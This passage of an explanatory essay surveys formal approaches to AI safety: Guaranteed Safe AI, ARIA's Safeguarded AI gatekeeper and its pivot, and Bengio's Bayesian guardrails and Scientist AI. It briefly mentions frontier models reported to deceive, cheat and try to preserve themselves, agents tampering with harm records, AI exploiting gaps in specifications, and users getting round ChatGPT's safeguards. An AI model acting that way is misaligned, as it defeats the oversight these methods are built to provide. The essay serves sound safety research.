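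The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard methods can learn. The paper gives an algorithm for this case. As the horizon T grows, its total risk in excess of the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor both shrink to zero. Convergence may be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) for the extra risk and T^(−1/(4n+2)) for the share of steps. For n = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent might ask on 72% of a million steps, and reducing the bound on extra risk tenfold would take a horizon 10²¹ times as long. These are worst-case bounds, so a real system could do much better.

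*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards where some mistakes are permanent. It proves that, under its algorithm, the total reward lost and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time. An early disaster that ended all rewards would make the loss grow in proportion to time, so the theorem implies that such disasters become less and less likely as the horizon grows, if good rewards were available without them.

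## Guaranteed Safe AI: proof relative to a model of the world

Under Guaranteed Safe AI, developers would write down how the world works and what must not happen, then prove that the system keeps the probability of the bad event below a stated limit. The approach does not depend on a safe base distribution, as a quantilizer does, or on a safe mentor, as an agent that asks for help does. Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the name in a 2024 paper for a family of existing research plans that took this approach. The paper has seventeen authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

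They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. The paper's model is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. (Better materials presumably helped too.)

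### The definition and what it leaves open

Write O for the possible observations, A for the actions and S for the states of the world. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, 𝒫(X) is the set of all subsets of X, and an asterisk means a sequence of any length. The formal definition has four parts:

- a policy π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)
- a world model m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))
- a safety specification ψ: Π × M → [0, 1], where Π and M are the sets of all policies and all world models
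- a verifier V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]), which computes or estimates ψ(π, m)

Together they make a Guaranteed Safe AI system if V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For a power grid, ψ could be the lowest probability of a year without a blackout that the model's credal sets allow. If the verifier returns the range 0.9991 to 0.9996, and the permissible set is everything from 0.999 up, the controller passes. If the range starts at 0.998, the engineers may have to run the verifier longer, since the definition allows verifiers whose estimates improve with time.

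A careless engineer could meet this definition with a world model in which power lines never fail. The paper's informal version of the definition rules out such a model by adding requirements that provide most of the safety but that no program can check. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also overestimate the range of what could happen.

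The upper limit of 1 on ψ isn't enough to stop a system from optimising further. In the video feed example, revenue could never reach 6, yet the robot still severely harmed users' well-being to gain the last fraction of a point. The permissible set removes the incentive to keep optimising, because a controller at 0.9991 gains nothing by reaching 0.9999. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the limit as a precondition, not a complete remedy. Specifications can also express more than reward functions usually can, including rules about the order of events, what would have happened otherwise, and how several possible runs of a system compare.

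### Scales of strength

The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how likely they are to work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against scientists' own | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standardised tests |
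| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Provably sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas that contain learned concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states |
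| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what is still unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A level 9 proof that people can read |

A level 5 world model may be feasible for some useful properties, because they don't depend on the world at all. Engineers can prove that a controller never sends a command above a certain voltage, whatever happens outside it, but they can't prove in the same way that the lights stay on, because the power station burns down in some possible world. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it. Bengio's work is at around level 2 and gives weights to many rival models of the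 world.

A level 7 specification would be the utility function U from the definition of goal alignment, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. The two families of definition overlap at that level, and an engineer writing such a specification would face every problem that assistance games and reflective goals face. Most of the paper's examples need much less. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that both versions behave alike and that the new one lacks certain security holes. At the other extreme is a "climate agent" that stabilises the climate without compromising ecosystems, for which the paper offers only a sentence or two on each part.

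Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Nobody can check every possible future, so a verifier at these levels often relies on a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists supermartingales as one kind. In its simplest form, a supermartingale is a function h that gives every state of the world a number of at least 0, and every unsafe state a number of at least 1. The average value of h after each step must never be higher than its current value. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is because the average starts at h(s₀) and can't rise, and h is at least 1 for every run that reaches an unsafe state, so the fraction of such runs can't exceed h(s₀).

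Suppose a grid has a bank of batteries so large that it never fills. Each hour the bank gains one unit of charge with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7, and otherwise loses one. A blackout happens when the charge reaches zero. The function h(k) = (2/3)ᵏ, where k is the number of units stored, meets all the conditions. With 20 units stored, the probability that a blackout ever happens is therefore at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. An AI system can do the hard work of finding h, and a short program that people have checked can confirm that h meets the conditions, so nobody has to trust the AI.

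The proof applies only to the batteries in the model. If the real chance of gaining a unit is 0.55, the risk of a blackout is about 1.8%, sixty times the proved limit. If that chance is 0.5, a blackout is certain eventually.

### When the model is wrong

The lower bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε limits the model's chance of being wrong at each of n steps, stays high over a long horizon only if the model is extremely accurate. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so 99% confidence over that year requires ε to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A better proof can't make up for a larger ε. If the proof limits the chance of a blackout to one in a million but the model has only a 99% chance of staying right, the overall limit is just over 1%.

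If engineers estimate ε from experience, the guarantee has the same weakness as testing. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, they would need around ten billion steps without an error, which is some 300 years of one grid's operation. They could pool data from many grids, but they would still be assuming that the future resembles the past, which was the complaint about the self-driving car.

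The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error as a violation, when most errors about a power grid are harmless. But it is optimistic in assuming that ε is the same for every policy. A developer who searches for the policy that scores best in the model will tend to find one that scores well because of the model's errors, as in the result that imperfect world models are exploitable. Harmful errors are then more common than the average error rate suggests.

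The paper proposes monitoring for signs that the model no longer fits the world, and handing control to a simpler backup system if they appear. A backup is useful because switching the controller off may not be an option, as with a self-driving car in motion. The paper also proposes deploying a system for a fixed term and verifying it again before renewal. Each proof then covers a shorter period, but the risk over a year of renewals is no lower unless someone corrects the model between terms.

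### A causal definition of harm

Many specifications need a definition of "harm", and an appendix to the paper offers one. It uses a causal model, which lists variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on others. To find the effect of an event, one changes the event, leaves its causes as they were, and recalculates everything that depends on it. In simplified form, X = x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if o′ would have happened had X been x′.

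The definition adds a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d, which represents what is normal or expected in the situation. Then X = x causes harm if the actual outcome o and some alternatives x′ and o′ satisfy two conditions:

1. u(o) < d.
2. X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

A robot carrying a spare umbrella passes a woman in the rain and doesn't offer it to her. She gets wet, so her utility is 0.6 instead of the 0.9 it would have been with the umbrella. The robot harmed her if the default utility is 0.7, but only failed to help her if the default is 0.5. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so the default determines what people may expect from it, and someone has to choose that default.

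The two conditions only compare utilities, so they require a ranking of outcomes and the default's place in it, not a full account of human values. But a specification that limits the amount of harm also requires the sizes of the losses, and one that covers many people requires a way to weigh their interests against each other.

It can also be impossible to avoid harm. Say a grid has enough power for only one of two towns, and the default is a home with the lights on. Whichever town the controller cuts off, it harms the residents, because the other choice would have kept their lights on. Dalrymple proposed a specification that compares the result with doing nothing:

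P(someone is injured who would not have been injured had the AI done nothing) ≤ δ,

where the weather and all other unknowns are the same in both cases. If both towns would have gone dark without the controller, saving one of them harms nobody. This also answers an earlier question about outcome bounds, since a disaster that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the system.

Comparing outcomes with what would happen if the controller did nothing can rule out actions that would prevent greater harm. Suppose that without the controller a large city would lose power and a village would keep it. The controller could save the city by cutting off the village, but if that would probably injure a villager, the specification forbids it, however many people in the city would be hurt. Some moral philosophers would agree with that rule and others would find it monstrous, so an engineer who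 chooses "doing nothing" as the baseline is taking a moral position. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that applying it within a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Can a few rules be enough?

David Dalrymple hopes to avoid most of these choices. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerning what is permitted or forbidden) holds that a few understandable constraints could be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, without a full account of what people value. Kolly and Segerie treat the hypothesis as one of the foundations of his plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread. The plan is to specify the absence of catastrophe first, perhaps with a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. That would leave more time to work on the harder problem of values.

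Let C be the event that the system obeys all the constraints, and D an existential catastrophe. Then

P(D) ≤ P(not C) + P(D | C).

A verifier can bound the first term. The hypothesis is that the second term is small for some short list of rules. If the first term is 0.01% and the second is 5%, the total is about 5%, and proving a tighter bound on the first term would barely lower it.

Dalrymple's leading candidate is a rule against crossing certain boundaries. He would define them with *Markov blankets*, sets of variables that separate the inside of something from the outside, so that all influence between the two passes through them. A person's blanket is roughly her skin and senses. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as saying that this approach takes little ethics or aesthetics. The rule would protect people from violence and pandemics, which cross the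 boundary, but the system probably couldn't cure their cancer, because cancer is inside the boundary.

The same post expresses doubt that any finite list of rules could ensure existential safety. That is too strong as stated, since the single rule "take no action" is a finite list. But the rules must also allow useful work, and the hypothesis is most doubtful when they do. Dalrymple himself thinks his approach is most likely to fail by producing a system that does nothing. He suggests that engineers could still specify some valuable jobs, such as robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or damaging buildings, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. He concedes that such jobs may not be enough to end the acute risk period, which Soares required of a safe AGI.

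Boundaries are least helpful where the danger is persuasion. A good argument and a manipulative one both enter through the eyes and ears, so a rule about blankets either allows both or forbids both. Dalrymple accepts a version of this objection. He thinks that until someone solves the full problem of aligning AI with human values, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. He therefore doesn't expect the hypothesis to cover general-purpose chatbots at that level, the main product that AI companies sell, because they would need full alignment first.

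### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Its original design was a *gatekeeper*, an assembly of AI models that decides what another AI may do. In the first of the design's three parts, AI models help experts write a mathematical model of one application and a specification for it. In the second, they search for proofs that a controller meets the specification, and a verified proof-checker confirms them. The third part trains the controller so that such proofs are possible. If verification fails during operation, a backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over. Dalrymple aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9.

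The candidate applications included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understand in principle, whose outcomes aren't dominated by small differences in starting conditions, and that range in size from trivial to currently impossible. He also required an existing method to beat. These were sensible choices for a first demonstration, but they leave out the poorly understood problems where a guarantee would be most valuable.

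The demonstrations were supposed to change global politics. Dalrymple modelled the choice that governments and companies face between unrestricted AI and a slower path, using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his model, cooperation on the slower path becomes a stable choice if that path takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. He estimated that people generally expected it to take 30 years and yield 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%.

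In November 2025, ARIA was about to choose a team to receive £18 million for the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. It stopped the selection and put the money into a broader set of tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. His first idea for demonstrating the new tools was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

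ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications, although first-round projects continued. The applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved the assumption wrong.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. Her programme thesis of May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*) adds a political reason for the change. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It starts with cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. Under an earlier American defence programme, attackers failed to break formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs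 then rose steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a continuing call for proposals worth £20 million, under which teams are to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. Among the theoretical projects, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on supermartingale certificates as active and several others as closed. One surviving physical application is a study of pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and is now developing and testing tools with companies.

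ARIA doesn't attribute the pivot to a failure of the mathematics, and there is no reason to doubt its explanation. But the programme has moved from power grids and clinical trials towards software, where critics always expected proofs to work. It was meant to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, and it is now much less likely to test that claim.

### Physics, biology and people

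Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the software in the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars was free of design errors for all legal inputs. The proof didn't cover the atmosphere, the machinery or a faulty transistor in the computer, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Andrew Dickson uses this example in the article that opened the 2024 discussion *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He argues more generally that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have only ever had estimates for machines in the physical world.

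Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter. He said that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity describe everything outside extreme places such as black holes, and that each branch of engineering has models that rest on them. Another participant answered that engineering models don't connect to fundamental physics in this way. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure, they argued, so engineers fill the gaps with measurements and build in large safety margins.

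Omohundro's point about physics does little to support his argument, even if it is right. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that perfect knowledge of physical laws wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that one can't deduce from the laws.

Biology is the clearest case. The 2024 paper proposes a system that checks DNA orders and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of activity in a single, specially simplified cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would require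 "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

These objections put a proof that a machine will never make anything harmful to humans far out of reach. They don't rule out a proof that it will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That proof needs no biology beyond the list, and Dalrymple and colleagues class it among the easy early tasks. A stricter specification would let the machine make only sequences on an approved list, which would stop new viruses but also most new research. Regulators could choose between these two specifications today without waiting for a theory of the cell, but neither would guarantee protection against engineered pandemics.

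People are even harder to model. As Dalrymple and colleagues observe, an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a form of AGI, and probably not one that anybody could read. They suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This can work for a driving system, because there is a limit to how fast pedestrians can run. For a system that gives advice, the set is either too narrow to trust or so wide that it includes a disastrous reaction to almost any sentence, so that no advice can be proved safe.

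The paper also gives two general replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. One is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write models down. Hatfield-Dodds would say that this only moves the problem, because developers must still convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and working out whether each is real.

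The other reply is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI needs only one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might choose. The AI might predict the results of its own plan well, or correct its mistakes as it goes, even if nobody could write a readable model that covers all the possible plans.

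### What cheap proofs change

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small modern model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. One possible reply is the method Tegmark describes in *Provably Safe AI*, which extracts the algorithm a neural network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves the code correct. His example, which he calls a toy, is a network that adds numbers. Another is to use a gatekeeper, which checks what the network produces rather than the network itself. An AI that nobody understands can submit a design with a proof that it meets its specification, and a simple program can check the proof and accept or reject the design.

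That arrangement depends on a large supply of proofs, and in 2024 proofs were very expensive. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and said that proofs would then become plentiful. He was largely right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes similar efforts elsewhere. The company Harmonic used its AI agent to prove that a faster version of an arithmetic library is equivalent to the original, and another firm is formalising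 the language that runs on Nvidia's chips.

Critics who objected to the cost of formal verification therefore need a new argument. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* offers one from complexity theory, proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This result concerns the worst case, and Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify rather than try to verify whatever they are given. Results on undecidability raise a similar issue. Solutions to NP-complete problems are also quick to check once someone has found them, and certificates rely on this property.

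A programmer in the 2024 discussion made a better argument. Proving that a program resists attack mostly requires describing what the program should do, but proving that it is no threat to anything else requires a specification that covers every way it could damage the rest of the world. For example, the program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's old database server. This example involves only software, which is the easiest case, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with it because the missing part is the statement to prove.

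Ammann makes much the same point about her own programme. As machines take over the proofs, people have to trust only the specifications and assumptions, but they need to audit those carefully. An AI that writes both the design and the proof will also look for the easiest design that meets the specification, so an omission in the specification does the same damage as one in a proxy objective. ARIA hopes that proofs will be harder to cheat on than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That will be true, but only for properties included in the specification.

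Some supporters have narrower goals for the method. Omohundro said in the discussion that he was focused on protecting infrastructure, so that an AI could not steal cryptographic keys or take over the hardware it runs on. One participant welcomed this as a supplement to alignment but pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in hiding, without verified hardware to restrain it. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge" and thought that the period before all AI ran on verified infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

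## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

Engineers can rarely be sure which world model is right, so Yoshua Bengio has developed a version of Guaranteed Safe AI that uses many. The system weights each model by how well it explains the data and calculates how likely a proposed action is to cause a defined harm H under each one. It blocks the action if a cautious combination of these probabilities exceeds a threshold C. H takes the place of the bad event B in an outcome bound, but C limits the probability of harm from a single action rather than over a whole horizon.

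*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits all the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the others outvote the member who is right. If the committee adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method also needs a rule for which ones to include.

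Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). By Bayes' rule, its posterior P(τ|D) given data D is proportional to P(τ) times the probability τ assigns to D. τ* denotes the true theory, and h(τ) is the probability that the proposed action causes H if τ is true. The aim is to find an upper limit on h(τ*) without knowing τ*.

### Independent data

Suppose that observations are drawn independently from the same distribution, like repeated tosses of one coin. Suppose also that the theories are distinct and form a finite or infinite list, and that the true theory, τ*, has a prior probability above zero. The posterior probability of τ* then tends to 1, so after some number of observations N it stays higher than that of any other theory.

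Let τ′ be the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. After N observations, h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′), because

P(τ*|D) h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′|D) h(τ′) ≥ P(τ*|D) h(τ*).

The left inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the right one because τ′ has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ*|D) gives the bound.

Nobody knows N, and there is no guarantee before N. Bengio and colleagues give no general rate, but they note that the logarithm of the true theory's lead over a rival grows with each observation by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between τ* and the rival. The lead can grow very slowly when theories differ only about rare disasters. Suppose the true theory gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 10,000 per observation, a rival gives it 1 in a million, and they agree about everything else. The true theory would need about 19,000 observations to gain a thousandfold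 lead, and on average about two of those would be disasters. Near misses could distinguish the theories sooner, but only if the theories also disagree about near misses.

### Data that depend on earlier actions

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data aren't independent, and the posterior of the true theory τ* may never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues show that it is still unlikely to fall far below its prior, because 1/P(τ*|D) is a supermartingale, like the function used to bound the risk of an empty battery. The expected next value of a supermartingale is never higher than its current value. The chance that 1/P(τ*|D) ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of τ* never falls below δ times its prior.

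This result justifies a rule for which theories count. Rank them by posterior, and keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is below δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) among the theories kept,

at every step and for every action. (The cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda uses much the same rule for models of a person.) Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is the risk that the designer accepts.

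This bound holds from the first observation, which makes it much more useful than one that holds only after an unknown N. But to choose α, the designer needs a lower limit on the prior of a theory that she can't identify. The bound also applies to each action separately. If every action carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of harm within 25 actions would be 93%.

### Three theories about a power line

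The power-grid agent that burned out a transmission line didn't know the line needed maintenance. Suppose a similar agent proposes to overload a line during a heatwave, H is a blackout, and C is 5%. Three theories about the line started with equal priors, and inspection records have since changed their weights.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of blackout if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
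| The line is worn | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| The line is cracked | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

The average estimate is the sum of the products, 1.37%, so a guardrail that uses it permits the action. The cracked line has the highest product, so the rule for independent data gives a bound of 60%, and a guardrail that uses this bound blocks the action.

Under the rule for dependent data, the decision varies with α. At α = 1%, the rule keeps all three theories and blocks the action. At α = 5%, it drops the theory that the line is cracked, the bound falls to 1%, and the action goes ahead. With priors of one third, the guarantee holds with almost 97% confidence at α = 1% and almost 85% at α = 5%. The paper also proves a simpler bound, which divides the highest product by δP(τ*). At 97% confidence this bound is 120%, so it doesn't rule out any probability of harm.

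Whether it is right to block the action depends on whether the designer trusts the weights. If she does, the chance of a blackout is 1.37%, well within the limit she chose, and blocking is over-cautious. The cautious bound is for a designer who doesn't trust the weights, because they depend on priors that somebody had to make up. To use it, she only has to believe that the true theory's prior wasn't too small, but she must then treat the line as cracked even though the odds are 49 to 1 against it. Neither rule includes the option of inspecting the line, which is what an engineer would do.

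### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms (a "bandit"). Each arm has a random list of ten digits, each zero or one, which the agent can see. A hidden list of the same length determines which positions count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

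The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, which the experimenters set at the best arm's expected reward. The agent therefore has a reason to choose the arms most likely to kill it. It starts with equal prior probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists, updates them after each reward, and plays for up to 25 steps.

The experimenters ran 10,000 episodes at each of several thresholds. One guardrail used the true probability of an explosion, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. Another used the posterior average, and the rest used the cautious bounds. With a low threshold, the true probability and the posterior average both prevented nearly all explosions. With a threshold of 10%, explosions were common even when the guardrail used the true probability, because the small risks added up. The dependent-data rule with α near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died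 but earned little. With α near 1, the rule rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The independent-data rule was about as conservative as the dependent-data rule with α near zero.

The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the cautious bounds to the plain average. But the test suited the average, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This meant the truth was always among the 1,024 theories and the weights were always right, and a designer needs caution least under those conditions.

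At larger values of α, the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but only because of the less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, and with α near zero the guardrail blocked almost everything.

### When the prior omits the truth

All these guarantees fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, each with a prior of one half. If one theory gives heads a probability of 70% and the other 30%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. A lead of ten heads makes the system more than 99.9% sure of the 70% theory, and a lead of ten tails makes it equally sure of the other.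 After 1,000 tosses, a lead of at least ten in either direction is more likely than not. The system will keep switching forever between being nearly certain of one false theory and nearly certain of the other.

The cautious bound can still be too low. If H happens on heads, the true risk is 50%. But when α is 0.1% and there have been ten more tails than heads, the rule drops the theory that heads has a 70% chance and reports a bound of 30%.

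If the data are independent and none of the candidate theories is true, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth overall. A theory can be closest because it predicts ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about disasters.

The obvious remedy is to consider more theories. Bengio's later work allows any theory that someone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that falls exponentially with length. Every known scientific model would then have some weight. But if the prior halves with each extra bit and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. The guardrail then has to account for a huge number of theories that the data haven't ruled out, including some in which ordinary actions end in disaster. Lowering α enough to include the true theory therefore makes the guardrail more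 cautious, and I see no setting of α that avoids this trade-off.

A mentor might solve the problem by showing the system which actions are harmless, an approach that Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. Another open problem is deriving bounds from partial theories, since a theory of the whole world would be too large to compute with.

Some rival theories make the same predictions until it is too late to prevent harm. For example, H may mean that harm has occurred on one theory and that someone has recorded harm on another. No data can distinguish these theories while the recording works. If an agent then tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

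### Several readings of one rule

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. Its world model generates theories, and a neural network called the inference machine uses them to give the probability of an answer to any question. One use of Scientist AI is to check the actions another AI proposes.

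People would write the safety rules in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, so the system would treat each reading of a rule as a further hypothesis. Suppose the rule is "do not cut off power to vulnerable people". The system gives a 60% probability to the reading that covers only hospitals, 30% to one that covers hospitals and care homes, and 10% to one that also covers anyone who relies on a medical device at home. If a grid controller proposes to disconnect a street where one resident uses a ventilator, only the third reading covers that resident.

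The probability of a violation, averaged over the readings, is 10%, so a guardrail with a 15% threshold allows the action. The proposal describes such averaging as a safety advantage of the Bayesian approach. But its step-by-step account of the guardrail uses the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading. That probability is close to 100% here, so the guardrail blocks the action. The stricter version protects the resident, but it needs a cut-off for "plausible". Without one, the controller could have to respect a reading that forbids any power cut that might affect a vulnerable person, and it could then hardly ever disconnect anything.

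Some of the theories might also contain an agent with a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda takes extra bits to describe, and ten extra bits cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. This is a weak defence when α has to be tiny, because theories slightly longer than the truth will then remain in the set. The cautious bound is a better defence, because adding a theory to the set can raise the highest harm estimate but never lower it. A deceptive theory therefore can't cause a dangerous action to be approved as long as the true theory is also in the set, though it could still cause good actions to be blocked.

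In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the plan (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio cites evidence that frontier models already deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

An ideal posterior has no goals, but developers would deploy a neural network that only approximates it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is very unlikely to produce, by chance, a network that understates risks in a coordinated way. LawZero presents the paper as a formal safety case in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

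The training data separate facts from claims. For instance, the data record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor has to estimate separately the probability that this claim is true. Users can then ask what is true instead of what a person would say.

A guardrail releases an answer only if the predictor estimates that doing so would raise the log-odds of H by less than a set amount, compared with withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Unlike with a limit on the probability itself, the highest probability allowed depends on the risk if the answer is withheld. With an allowed increase of 0.1, the risk can rise from one in a million to about 1.1 in a million, or from 10% to 10.9%.

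The paper calls a predictor dangerous if, over its whole deployment behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of H by more than a second, system-wide limit. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their distance from the ideal posterior. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most their product, one in a billion. The proof is short because a bound that holds in every group also holds on average. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either number in practice, so confidence that the probability is low depends on their arguments that both numbers are small.

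The paper illustrates R with a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before serious harm results. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The figure is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the argument is much weaker without it. A predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1% of predictors have that flaw, R is at least 1%. According to an appendix, harmful predictors can be far more common than claimed if their errors line up with changes that hardly affect the training score.

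### Why training might not favour dangerous predictors

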